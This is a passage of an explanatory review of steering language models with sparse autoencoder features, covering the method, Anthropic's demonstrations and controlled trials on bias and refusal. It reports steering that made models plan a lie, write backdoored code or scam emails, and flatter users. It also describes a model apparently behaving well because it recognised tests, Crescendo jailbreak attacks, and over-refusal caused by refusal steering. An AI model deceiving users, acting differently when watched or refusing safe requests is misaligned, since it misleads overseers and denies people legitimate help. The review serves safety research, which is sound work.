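# Steering language models with sparse autoencoder features for safety, and predicting the side effects

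## Sparse autoencoder features and how they are steered

Feature steering changes a language model's behavior by altering its activations, the numbers it computes between reading the input text and producing the next word. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network, splits these activations into thousands or millions of features. Many of the features match something a person can name, such as a famous bridge, a bug in a piece of code or a refusal. An engineer can then turn a single feature up or down to change the output. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) turned up a refusal feature to make a small model refuse dangerous requests more often. The model also got worse at tasks unrelated to refusal. Whether steering can serve as a safeguard depends largely on such side effects.

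Prompting changes the text that goes into a model, and fine-tuning changes its weights, the numbers set during training. Steering edits the model's intermediate results and leaves the text and weights unchanged, so an operator can switch it on for one request and off for the next. It requires access to the model's internals, which a customer who only sends text to a hosted model normally lacks.

### The residual stream and superposition

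A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token. Every layer takes in this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back on. If xₙ is the vector that reaches layer n, and gₙ(xₙ) is what the layer computes, then the next layer receives

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + gₙ(xₙ)

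The formula leaves out that some layers also use the vectors of earlier tokens. The running total is called the residual stream, an idea that Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, credits Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) with introducing. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token. Layers also use the stream to pass information to later layers. *Talking Heads* traced a mechanism in two language models where some layers write features into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read them.

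A vector added at layer 6 is therefore still part of the total at layer 30, unless a layer in between cancels it, and every layer along the way computes with the altered total. This is why one addition is enough to steer a model, and why it can also cause side effects.

In Phi-3 Mini, the small Microsoft model that O'Brien and colleagues steered, such a vector holds 3,072 numbers per token. If every concept needed a direction at an exact right angle to all the others, the model would have room for only 3,072 concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more concepts than this by using directions that are almost at right angles, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for vastly more of those. Concepts stored this way interfere with each other. If two directions of length one have a cosine of 0.05 between them, a concept present at strength 10 along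 the first registers at 0.5 along the second, even though the second concept is absent. This interference does little harm while only a few concepts are present at a time, but storing concepts this way means that no single one of the 3,072 numbers stands for anything in particular. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) based *Scaling Monosemanticity* on the hypothesis and found it useful in practice, but conceded that researchers have not tested it much.

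### Training the autoencoder

An SAE is a method for finding those directions without anyone listing the concepts first. Researchers run the language model over a large body of text, record the vector x at one place in the model, and train the SAE to rebuild x from a short list of active features. The encoder computes how strongly each feature is present:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here x has D numbers and i counts through F features, with F usually much larger than D. The vector wᵢ holds the encoder's weights for feature i, the number bᵢ is its bias, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero. The output fᵢ(x) is the feature's activation. A negative bias lets the encoder ignore small readings that come only from overlap with other directions. The decoder then adds up the active features:

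x̂ = b₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a decoder direction, a vector of D numbers that feature i contributes in proportion to its activation. The vector b₀ is a constant offset, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts all the weights and biases to make the following loss small, on average over the recorded vectors:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The bars ‖ ‖ stand for the length of a vector. The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, penalizes total feature activation, and the number λ sets how much accuracy to give up for fewer active features. Templeton and colleagues include the factor ‖dᵢ‖ because without it, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model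 Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, prevent this in their baseline SAE by holding every direction at length one.

The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate how strongly features are active, which they call shrinkage. For a single feature with a direction of length one and a true strength s, the loss is (s − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = s − λ/2. Their gated SAE uses one computation to decide whether a feature is active and another to estimate how strongly, and applies the penalty only to the first. Other designs drop the penalty. The Top-k SAE that O'Brien and colleagues trained keeps the 32 largest activations out of 24,576 features and sets the rest to zero.

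Even a very large SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and in the largest SAE roughly 65% of the features were dead, meaning never active over a sample of ten million tokens. The reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. The difference between an activation and its reconstruction, e = x − x̂, is called the reconstruction error. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) reports that Engels and colleagues named this error the "dark matter" of SAEs and could predict substantial parts of it from the original activation. The error is therefore not just noise, and a steering method has to handle it in some way.

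### One steered forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to next-token scores. Templeton and colleagues steer it as follows.

1. The model processes the text as usual up to the chosen layer, which yields x.
2. The encoder computes all feature activations, among them f, the activation of the feature to be steered. The decoder produces the ordinary reconstruction x̂, and the program stores the error e = x − x̂.
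3. The program overwrites f with a chosen value c and leaves every other activation alone.
4. The decoder runs on the edited list. Only one term has changed, so the result is x̂ + (c − f)d, where d is the feature's decoder direction.
5. The program adds the stored error back and hands the sum to the next layer.

Written out, the next layer receives x̂ + (c − f)d + (x − x̂). The two reconstructions cancel, which leaves

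x' = x + (c − f)d

This procedure is called clamping. Because step 5 adds back the reconstruction error, the next layer receives the original activation plus (c − f)d, however poor the reconstruction was. Clamping a feature to the value it already has therefore changes nothing. Without step 5, the next layer would receive x̂ + (c − f)d, and the model would lose everything that the SAE failed to capture. Any change in behaviour would then reflect both the steering and the damage from the lossy reconstruction. O'Brien and colleagues treat the error term as optional in their formal description but include it in their main experiments.

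Adding the error back does not correct the direction d. If training produced a d that blends two concepts, steering along it changes both. Adding the error back also does not remove the effect of shrinkage. In the one-feature example above, the error includes the missing λ/2, so the stream ends up slightly above the value c that the engineer set.

### Clamping, additive steering and ablation

Additive steering skips the question of how active the feature is:

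x' = x + ad

The number a is fixed in advance. The two methods give the same result only when c − f equals a. The table shows this for clamping to 12 and adding 9.

| Activation f before steering | Change from clamping to 12 | Level after clamping | Change from adding 9 | Level after adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +12 | 12 | +9 | 9 |
| 3 | +9 | 12 | +9 | 12 |
| 12 | 0 | 12 | +9 | 21 |
| 15 | −3 | 12 | +9 | 24 |

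If the feature's activation was 3, clamping it to 12 and adding 9 have the same effect. If it was 15, clamping lowers it by 3, while additive steering still raises it by 9. Duan chose additive steering to avoid these sign flips, in which one setting amplifies a feature in some contexts and suppresses it in others. Such flips could be a problem for a safeguard. Clamping a refusal feature to 12 strengthens it on most tokens but weakens it wherever it was already higher, and those may be the tokens where the model was most likely to refuse. Additive steering avoids this, but it pushes an already strong feature far past its usual range.

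Ablation switches a feature off by clamping it to c = 0, so that x' = x − fd. It removes whatever activation was present and does nothing on tokens where the feature was inactive. Subtracting a fixed amount is less precise. With a = −9, a feature at 15 drops to 6, while a feature at 3 drops to −6 and the stream points the opposite way along d. The encoder never outputs a negative activation, so the SAE has no natural examples of a feature at −6. Engineers sometimes choose negative values deliberately, as Templeton and colleagues do when they clamp features below zero to push a model away from a concept.

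Steering can also be multiplicative. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), which deals with image models, multiplies all active features by a factor γ, decodes them, and subtracts the unscaled reconstruction to get the steering vector. For a single feature, this gives x' = x + (γ − 1)fd, which amplifies the feature only where it is already present.

The methods also differ in how much compute they need. Clamping requires running the encoder at every steered token, because f changes from token to token. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) points out that with additive steering, an engineer can compute the vector once, store it, and steer without running the SAE.

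### What a steering run has to fix

Steering requires choosing which features to change. O'Brien and colleagues asked Phi-3 Mini for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and collected the features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal, which gave them fewer than 100. They then clamped candidates to 12 on a sample of 250 test prompts and kept the one that raised refusals of unsafe prompts most consistently. Other methods, including the one in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), compare feature activations across contrasting datasets and use the results to build a direction for the task. A poor choice of feature can make a model less safe. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), steering a random feature drove refusal rates close to zero on both safe and unsafe prompts.

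Researchers disagree about how well SAE steering can work at its best. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, favored simple baselines over SAEs, while *Steering LLMs?* (2026) responded that SAEs can outperform those baselines. Steering quality depends heavily on which features an experimenter selects, so a poor average score does not show that well-chosen features steer poorly.

The next choice is the layer and the SAE together, because a feature exists only in the dictionary of one SAE, trained at one place in one model. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle of the network, where they expected abstract features. O'Brien and colleagues chose the sixth layer for convenience, because their SAE reached a far lower training loss there. The SAE may also come from a different model than the one it steers. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen,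 2026) studied three chat models, and for two of them it used SAEs that others had trained on the base model, the version before chat training.

Researchers also differ in which tokens they steer. Templeton and colleagues steer every token, while *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* steers all but the first. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen include the markers that frame a chat turn and each newly generated token, whereas Duan steers only the final token of a 48-token passage and measures the immediate effect. This choice matters for side effects because a test on the final token alone misses two consequences of steering every token: later tokens draw on altered vectors from earlier ones, and the model builds on words it wrote under steering.

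Steering strength is the hardest setting to compare across papers. Templeton and colleagues measure it in multiples of the feature's maximum activation over the SAE's training data. They typically use values between −10 and 10, and at around ±100 the model tends to repeat one token endlessly. Values within the feature's natural range seldom had interesting effects, and they suspect this is because a concept normally activates several related features together, while steering changes only one. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* also multiplies by the maximum, but adds the result, whereas Templeton and colleagues clamp the feature to it. O'Brien and colleagues clamp to raw activation values, using 10 and 12 for Phi-3 Mini but 2.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen scale the decoder direction to length one, then add a multiple of it.

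If a feature has a maximum activation of 8, a current activation of 3, and a decoder direction of length one, a steering strength of "5" can mean four different things.

| Convention | What "5" does | Units of d added |
|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | clamps to 5 × 8 = 40 | 37 |
| *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* | adds 5 × 8 | 40 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | clamps to 5 | 2 |
| Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen | adds 5 | 5 |

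"Maximum activation" is an imprecise unit because it depends on the texts searched. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) takes the maximum over its evaluation prompts, and that value may differ from the maximum over an SAE's training data.

The same steering strength is also a larger change in some models than in others, relative to the length of the residual stream. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured the average length at the layers they steered and found about 1,577 for a Qwen model, 772 for a Gemma model and 35 for a Llama model. Adding 10 units therefore shifts the Qwen stream by 0.6% of its length and the Llama stream by 29%, so they tested strengths up to 1,000 on Qwen but only up to 10 on Llama. In the Qwen model, the average length fell to about 840 on generated tokens, so the same strength is nearly twice as large relative to the stream in the answer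 as in the prompt. The strength needed also varies between features. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that a feature whose decoder direction has many close neighbours can make a model refuse at a much smaller strength than an isolated feature.

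## Demonstrations and documented uses of feature steering

Most public evidence of feature steering outside controlled trials comes from demonstrations in which researchers choose a feature, steer it on a prompt and publish the output. Less evidence comes from tests of models before release, and the few documented live uses were short or experimental.

### The Claude 3 Sonnet demonstrations

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then offering to the public. They searched their SAEs mainly by running prompts about a concept and looking for the most active features, often keeping only those that were active on a whole set of such prompts and inactive on contrasting ones. They then clamped these features. The table gives strengths in multiples of each feature's maximum activation.

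| Feature | Clamped to | Output without steering | Output with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10× | Describes itself as an AI with no physical form | Describes itself as the bridge |
| Transit infrastructure | 5× | Advises walking to the grocery store | Advises walking across the bridge |
| Code error | 3× | Gives the right result for working code | Invents an error message |
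| Code error | −5× | Reports the error in faulty code | Gives the result that working code would have produced |
| Addition | 5× | Multiplies 1 by 2 and answers 2 | Answers 3 and explains that the function adds |
| Unsafe code | 5× | Writes a sound C program | Reserves too little memory and never frees it |
| Sycophantic praise | 5× | Tells a user that "Stop and smell the roses" is an old saying | Praises the user as a genius for inventing it |
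| Scam emails | 10× | Refuses to write an email asking for money | Writes one asking for $1,000,000 |

Templeton and colleagues had named the features based on the texts that activated them. In the bridge and transit examples, the feature was inactive on the prompt until they clamped it. A description based on input text therefore predicted the model's output when they clamped the feature, which is evidence that the feature helps cause the behavior.

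The code error feature is the best-supported example because steering it in either direction had the expected effect. It activated on bugs in Python, C and Scheme but not on a misspelled word in English prose. When the researchers clamped it to −5× and added a marker for a new line of code to the prompt, the model rewrote the faulty function without the bug. They called this result delicate because it depended on the details of the prompt.

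Other safety-relevant features also had strong effects. With a secrecy feature at 5×, the model used its scratchpad, where it reasons before answering, to plan a lie to the user. A backdoor feature made it write code that opened a port and passed a user's input through. When completing a sentence about a nurse, the unsteered model offered both "he" and "she", but a feature for awareness of gender bias at 5× made it say that a feminine pronoun was typical and then discuss the stereotype behind that choice. Turning up this feature to reduce bias would therefore have produced more gendered completions.

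When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for hatred and slurs to 20× its maximum activation, the model alternated between racist text and passages in which it condemned itself and called for its own removal from the internet. They found this unnerving and thought the self-condemnation, which the feature's label didn't describe, suggested a kind of internal conflict. It may also mean that the model's safety training was still affecting the text while the steering pushed against it.

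Most of the safety demonstrations made the model behave worse. That is a reasonable way to test whether a feature affects a behavior, but a safeguard has to make bad behavior rarer, including on prompts that nobody chose in advance. Templeton and colleagues wrote that many features seem plausibly useful for safety, but that their work does not show that any actually are. Anthropic repeated this in its public summary and noted that people with access to a model's weights have simpler ways to remove its safeguards.

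The researchers also made a small comparison with steering vectors built without an SAE. Using the few example prompts that had led them to a feature, they subtracted the average activity on the negative examples from the average on the positive ones. In most cases, steering along the resulting direction did not change behavior as expected, even when steering with the feature did. With so few examples, a difference vector also captures any other differences between the positive and negative prompts. The researchers do not claim that the comparison was rigorous, and the result applies only when very few examples are available.

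### Why selected examples give no failure rate

A published example shows that steering can work. Estimating how often it fails requires counting both successes and failures on prompts chosen without regard to the result. Templeton and colleagues aimed to check whether features have the effects their labels suggest, not to measure how often steering fails.

Even on random prompts, a short run of successes is weak evidence that steering works reliably. If steering fails with probability p on each prompt, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 20 prompts, this chance is 5% when p is about 14%, so 20 successes are compatible with a failure on one prompt in seven. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 successes in a row. This calculation assumes that the prompts are a random sample, so it doesn't apply to hand-picked examples.

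The demonstrations also don't measure most side effects. The sycophancy example shows one flattering reply, but the same steered model might also have approved faulty code, agreed with a wrong diagnosis or become less accurate at arithmetic. Finding out would require testing the steered and unsteered models on the same unrelated tasks. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) made this kind of comparison for social bias.

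Another problem with strong settings, such as clamping to 10×, is that they test only the part of a feature's range where its label fits. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well the text matched the label for about 1,000 activations of each of four features. The match was close for strong activations and weaker for weak ones. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical essay, points out that the median text on which the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active has nothing to do with the bridge, and roughly estimates from the published graph that the label fits fewer than 10% of the feature's activations. Turning the feature off would also remove its weak activations, whose role in the model nobody has described.

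The essay also counted 22 safety-relevant features from the SAE with about 1 million features and found related features for only seven of them in the list for the 34-million-feature SAE. A safeguard that depends on one feature could therefore lose it when engineers train a new SAE. A reader replied that Anthropic's lists were probably not exhaustive and was 80% confident that full access to the features would reveal more matches, so the count of seven is a lower bound.

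### A replication on Llama 3.1

Outside researchers could not inspect Claude 3 Sonnet, so in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated the main demonstrations on Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta. They used existing SAEs for all 32 layers, each with about 32,000 features, and feature labels written by another language model. They steered one feature at a time and compared 70-token continuations.

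The basic result held for a coffee feature in layer 18, which was active on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese. Steering it changed what the model wrote about. Steering also worked for several more abstract features, but not for others. The table lists examples of both.

| Feature label | Layer | Coefficient | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee and related terms | 18 | 2 | Favorite drink changes from a margarita to coffee |
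| Regret, mourning and sadness | 17 | 10 | Cheerful openings continue as sad stories |
| Hypothetical phrases such as "would have" | 19 | 15 | Hypothetical phrasing appears even in an account of photosynthesis |
| Tennis | 16 | 1 | Favorite sport changes from baseball to soccer |
| Tennis | 16 | 2 | Favorite sport changes to tennis |
| Effects of coffee on health | 15 | 5 | Favorite drink changes to coffee |
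| Effects of coffee on health | 15 | 6 and 8 | The text names hot tea first and coffee later |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | 18 | 2, 5 and 10 | Example of a bird changes from a hummingbird to an American robin |

The useful steering strength varied from feature to feature, so a good setting for one might not suit another. A coefficient of 2 was enough for the layer 18 coffee feature, while some others had no visible effect below 10. The feature for coffee and health worked at 5 but damaged the syntax at 8.

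These coefficients are not multiples of a maximum activation, so they cannot be compared with the strengths in the Claude experiments. The method is also ambiguous, because the main text describes multiplicative steering, which would leave an inactive feature inactive, while the appendix describes additive steering. Additive steering fits the results better, since coffee steering worked on a prompt that did not mention coffee.

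Ronge and colleagues got the best compromise between effect and control by steering in the middle layers. Steering in early layers tended to make the output chaotic, and steering in late layers tended to change little. A plausible reason is that more layers process an early change than a late one. Anthropic also chose a middle layer, although it lacked the resources to compare layers quantitatively. Ronge and colleagues also found three features labeled "references to coffee", in layers 6, 19 and 29, which affected the output differently. The one in layer 29 responded to the letters "coff", and steering against it made the model avoid the word "coffin" in a sentence about a funeral.

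Some of their examples also show side effects. They steered with a coefficient of −10 against a feature labeled as covering exposure to hazards or influential experiences. On a prompt about chemical experiments, the unsteered model recommended protective glasses, while the steered model omitted them and gave general advice about pouring and mixing chemicals. On a prompt about photography, where exposure means the amount of light reaching the sensor, steering also removed the word "exposure". In another test, steering against coffee on a prompt about a Swedish breakfast replaced the coffee with an unnamed "100% natural" product and added claims about vitamins and weight loss.

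Ronge and colleagues' examination has the same weakness as the demonstrations it tests, because they also selected their examples and report no failure rate. They argue that even a few easily found failures are a cause for concern in a safety-critical method. That is a reason to doubt that steering is generally reliable, but an engineer who tests many features might still find a dependable one. The tennis result is also hard to interpret, because it rests on a single continuation at each strength. The model samples its words partly at random, so any slight disturbance might have changed baseball to soccer. Repeating the prompt many times without steering, with the tennis feature, and with a random direction of equal length would show whether the tennis feature was responsible.

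They conclude that safety research should prioritize predicting and controlling a model's output over interpreting its internals. They compare steering to a drug. Regulators approve drugs without a full account of every molecular pathway, but they require trials that document benefits and side effects across varied patients. A comparable trial of steering would need far more than one continuation per setting.

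### Steering as a diagnostic

Researchers can also use steering to find out why a model behaves as it does. The change only has to last for the experiment, so a method too unreliable for daily use can still be informative.

Templeton and colleagues used feature steering to correct a false claim by Claude 3 Sonnet. When they asked it to forget a word, the model wrote that it had done so, although a transformer cannot delete text it has already read. They looked at the features active just before the answer and found one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they clamped this feature to twice its maximum activation, the model wrote out the word and added that it could not forget it. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. The researchers had not predicted that a conflict feature would matter here, and they see such unplanned discoveries as an advantage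 of SAEs over methods that start from a chosen concept. This was only one prompt, so it does not show that either feature would correct other false statements.

They also investigated the model's assistant persona, the character in which it answers users. One feature was active across many prompts in the chat format. When they set that feature to −2×, the model answered "Who are you?" by calling itself a person who was there to help. The researchers speculated that the feature plays an important part in the persona.

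OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) applied feature steering to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad output, such as insecure code, can lead it to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The researchers used an SAE to compare activations before and after such fine-tuning and found several features that resembled misaligned personas. Steering toward the most influential one, a "toxic persona" feature, made the original model give misaligned answers, and steering away from it reduced such answers in the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples could also restore good behavior, so developers can use steering to diagnose the problem and then fix it another way.

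Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes the use of steering in pre-release testing. The model often recognized test scenarios as tests, so it might have behaved well only for that reason. The testers suppressed internal representations related to being evaluated and ran the scenarios again. Some of these interventions increased misaligned behavior. In principle, this kind of test does not require an SAE, since testers can also build a steering vector from the difference between prompts that look like tests and prompts that look real.

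Side effects make this kind of audit harder to interpret. If suppressing a representation makes a model behave worse, the model may have been behaving well because it recognized a test, or the intervention may have damaged something else that supported good behavior. Comparing the result with that of unrelated directions of the same size helps to distinguish these explanations, but not conclusively, because a direction related to testing may overlap with features for suspicion, fiction or caution. The evidence is also a developer's account of tests on its own model.

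### Steered models in live use

Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes the best-known steered model, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. The public could use it for 24 hours in the week that the Claude 3 Sonnet paper came out. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the model's first suggestion for a pet pelican's name was "Golden Gate".

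Anthropic described the intervention as precise and surgical, but also warned users to expect unexpected and even jarring behavior. These descriptions can both be accurate, because the edit changed only one feature among millions but turned it up on every token of every conversation, so the bridge also appeared in answers where it was irrelevant. That was the appeal of the demonstration, but a refusal feature applied in the same constant way could cause over-refusal, where the model turns down requests that are safe to answer.

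Anthropic later invited developers to apply for a Beta Steering API, which would let their programs steer a subset of Claude's features. The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek at the future* reported that testers would share their projects and give feedback in return for access. On the sign-up form, Anthropic permitted only experimental use, not production use, and reserved the right to discontinue the service at any time. Anthropic was therefore willing to let outsiders steer its model, but the offer is not evidence that anyone relied on steering in a finished product.

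The interpretability company Goodfire marketed steering as an engineering tool. Its *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, from November 2024, presented steering as a supplement to prompting and often a replacement for fine-tuning. The proposed uses included sliders for how concise or technical an answer should be, and separate settings for different groups of customers. Steering could also be conditional, so that a customer service agent would offer bigger discounts when the model detected an angry customer. Conditional steering limits side effects because a feature that stays unsteered on most requests cannot disturb the answers to them. However, if the detector mistakes a blunt customer for an angry one, the steering switches on in the wrong conversation.

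The post offers little evidence. Goodfire says it drew on work with customers, but it names none and gives no figures for how often steering succeeded. One chart shows average response length at different settings of a conciseness feature. The chart supports the claim that steering can be gradual, but shorter answers may also leave out information the user needed. A second illustration shows a single response from "Conscious Llama", a model steered through several features to discuss consciousness at length.

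In February 2026, Goodfire added a notice to the post that it had deprecated its SAE demo interface and API. Goodfire gave no reason in the notice, so the deprecation is not evidence that steering failed technically.

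## Controlled trials on bias, refusal and toxicity

Two controlled trials from 2024 compared steered and unsteered models on the same tests. Anthropic tested whether steering could reduce social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet, and O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it could make Phi-3 Mini refuse more dangerous requests. Both teams changed the behavior they targeted, but they also changed behavior with no obvious connection to it. Later trials on other models suggest that the amount of damage depends heavily on which feature is steered, how strongly it is steered, and which test is used.

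### Social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic took 29 features from its largest SAE. Most concerned bias or politics, such as ageism, gender stereotypes, left-wing ideology, opposition to abortion and impartiality. A few were less related, such as one for Asian food. The researchers steered each feature at nine strengths between −20 and 20, a range they call arbitrary.

They used two tests of bias and two of ability. BBQ measures how much a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about people, in nine categories such as age, religion and disability. The other bias test was a set of multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration. The ability tests were MMLU, which has exam questions from 57 subjects, and PubMedQA, which has questions about medical research.

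Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 had relatively little effect on MMLU accuracy, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range. The researchers were surprised that the limits were the same for all 29 features. Results on PubMedQA were similar. The *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) includes an example with the gender bias awareness feature at 12. Asked to complete a sentence about a nurse, the model wrote about elementary school teachers instead, in increasingly garbled English. The scale appears to be the same as in Anthropic's earlier demonstrations, where the Golden Gate Bridge and scam email examples both used a strength of 10. If so, both examples used a strength at which the model had already lost some of its general ability.

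Several features had strong effects within the usable range. The table shows the changes as the steering strength rose from −5 to 5. Anthropic writes them as percentages, but they appear to be percentage points, since it calls a drop from 25% to nearly zero a 25% decrease.

| Feature | Measure | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score | +10 |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias score | +13 |
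| Opposition to abortion | Answers against abortion | +50 |
| Opposition to abortion | Answers against immigration | +21.6 |
| Immigrants taking jobs | Answers against immigration | +3.9 |
| Left-wing ideologies | Answers against abortion | −47 |
| Left-wing ideologies | Answers against immigration | About −25 |
| Political neutrality | Answers against abortion | +18 |
| Political neutrality | Answers against immigration | +24 |

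The abortion and left-wing features moved the abortion answers in the direction their labels suggest. Turning up the gender feature raised the model's bias scores, as the earlier demonstration had suggested. It raised the age bias score more than the gender bias score, although the feature may not respond to text about age. On immigration, the abortion feature had more than five times the effect of the feature about immigrants taking jobs. An engineer choosing features by label would have picked the weaker one to steer answers on immigration, and would have accidentally changed those answers when steering on abortion.

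Some of these side effects may reflect real associations. In some countries, people who oppose abortion are more likely to oppose immigration, and a model trained on their writing may have learned the connection. Anthropic also suggests that correlations between concepts could explain the result. These effects are still unwanted if the goal is to change the answers on only one topic.

Two features, one for neutrality and one for multiple perspectives, gave the most encouraging result. Turning up either one tended to reduce bias in all nine BBQ categories. Raising the multiple perspectives feature from 0 to 5 lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, but the overall bias score by only about 3%. BBQ accuracy held steady with this feature and fell slightly with the neutrality feature. The drop may have occurred because some BBQ questions can be answered from their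 text, and a model that leans toward "cannot be determined" gets those wrong.

The political neutrality feature is harder to judge. It raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which Anthropic interprets as neutral, but a model guessing between two options would also score 50%. The same feature raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 24 percentage points, so an operator using it to make a model more even-handed would need to check whether the new answers were balanced.

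Sampling noise makes it hard to draw conclusions about small effects. Anthropic estimated the model's preferences from ten sampled answers to each question. If the model is evenly split on a question, ten answers give a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10), or about 16 percentage points. Averaging over 100 such questions reduces this to 1.6 points, and averaging over 1,000 reduces it to half a point. Sampling noise alone is therefore unlikely to explain a change of 21.6 points, but Anthropic acknowledges that it could have missed subtle effects. Some surprising results picked out afterward may also be due to chance, since 29 features and 11 kinds of bias give 319 combinations to pick from. Repeating the test on new questions would show which results hold.

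Anthropic concluded that steering may not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes. It tested 29 features out of millions, used only multiple-choice questions, and steered the model both while it read the user's question and while it answered.

### Refusal in Phi-3 Mini

O'Brien and colleagues tested a more direct safety use by clamping one refusal feature, number 22373, and measuring refusals on two sets of prompts. WildGuard contains safe and unsafe prompts, many of them disguised as role-play or hypothetical scenarios. XSTest includes safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. They tested general ability with MMLU, GSM8K (grade-school math problems) and TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions).

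The table shows the main results in percent. The gap is the share of unsafe WildGuard prompts that the model refused minus the share of safe ones it refused. A model that refused everything would have a gap of zero.

| Setting | Unsafe refused | Safe refused | Gap | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.33 | 6.03 | 52.30 | 68.80 | 82.50 |
| System prompt | 69.50 | 18.10 | 51.40 | 68.00 | 83.50 |
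| Attention steering | 91.60 | 56.40 | 35.20 | 56.30 | 69.10 |
| Feature 22373 at 10 | 90.65 | 40.63 | 50.02 | 58.62 | 69.98 |
| Feature 22373 at 12 | 96.02 | 68.36 | 27.66 | 35.98 | 35.56 |
| Feature 20528 at 12 | 79.10 | 19.47 | 59.63 | 57.51 | 76.88 |

With the clamp at 12, the model refused nearly all unsafe prompts but also more than two thirds of the safe ones, and its MMLU score came within 11 points of the 25% expected from guessing. A clamp of 10 gave most of the safety benefit with much smaller side effects. Going from 10 to 12 raised refusals of unsafe prompts by 5 points and of safe prompts by 28 points, and lowered the MMLU score by another 23 points.

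Feature 22373 mostly made the model refuse more prompts of every kind, as the gap column shows. It did not help the model tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, and clamping it to 12 made the model much worse at this. Feature 20528, found in the same search, did improve the distinction. A search that also penalized refusals of safe prompts would have favored 20528 over 22373, so the main results partly reflect how the researchers picked the feature. Clamping both features to 12 was worse than clamping either one alone: the model refused 90.26% of safe prompts and solved only 8.34% of the math problems.

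O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark answers, so over-refusal does not explain the loss of ability. The steered model answered MMLU questions, but wrongly, and chose option C far more often than any other. The SAE itself was not responsible either, because when they ran the model on the SAE's reconstructions without steering, its MMLU score fell by only about 2 points and its GSM8K score rose slightly.

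Steering lowered accuracy in every broad area of MMLU. Accuracy in high school world history fell from 81% to 27%. College mathematics lost only 5 points, but the unsteered model scored just 35% on it, so the score had little room to fall. On GSM8K, a math benchmark where the unsteered model scored 82.50%, steering cut accuracy by more than half.

To test whether the damage was specific to the refusal feature, the researchers also steered a feature for Western philosophy, which has no apparent link to safety. This could lower benchmark scores even more than steering the refusal feature did. The model produced the false claim that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles, and it answered a question about canceling a phone subscription with a discussion of Kant. In the 250-prompt search, clamping the philosophy feature also cut refusals of unsafe prompts from about 58% to 34% and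 raised refusals of safe ones from about 6% to 30%, so the model refused safe and unsafe prompts at nearly the same rate. These results are evidence against the idea that the damage is specific to steering for safety, though one comparison feature cannot show how typical they are.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested longer attacks with Crescendo, in which another language model takes up to ten turns to lead the conversation toward a harmful request. Over five topics, clamping to 12 cut the average success rate of the attacks from 55.92% to 32.58%. With the system prompt, the rate was 29.36%. But in a separate set of Crescendo runs with what appears to be the same system prompt, attacks succeeded 71.2% of the time. The researchers cite the difficulty of using a language model as the judge. The 23-point drop from clamping is weak evidence, because results for what is apparently the same condition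 differed by about 40 points.

### The repeat on Llama 3.1

The same team repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B and described the results as similar, but their figures show a better trade-off at low steering strengths and a sudden collapse at higher ones. The table gives the results, in percent, for the better of two refusal features.

| Clamp | Unsafe WildGuard refused | Safe WildGuard refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
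|---|---|---|---|---|---|
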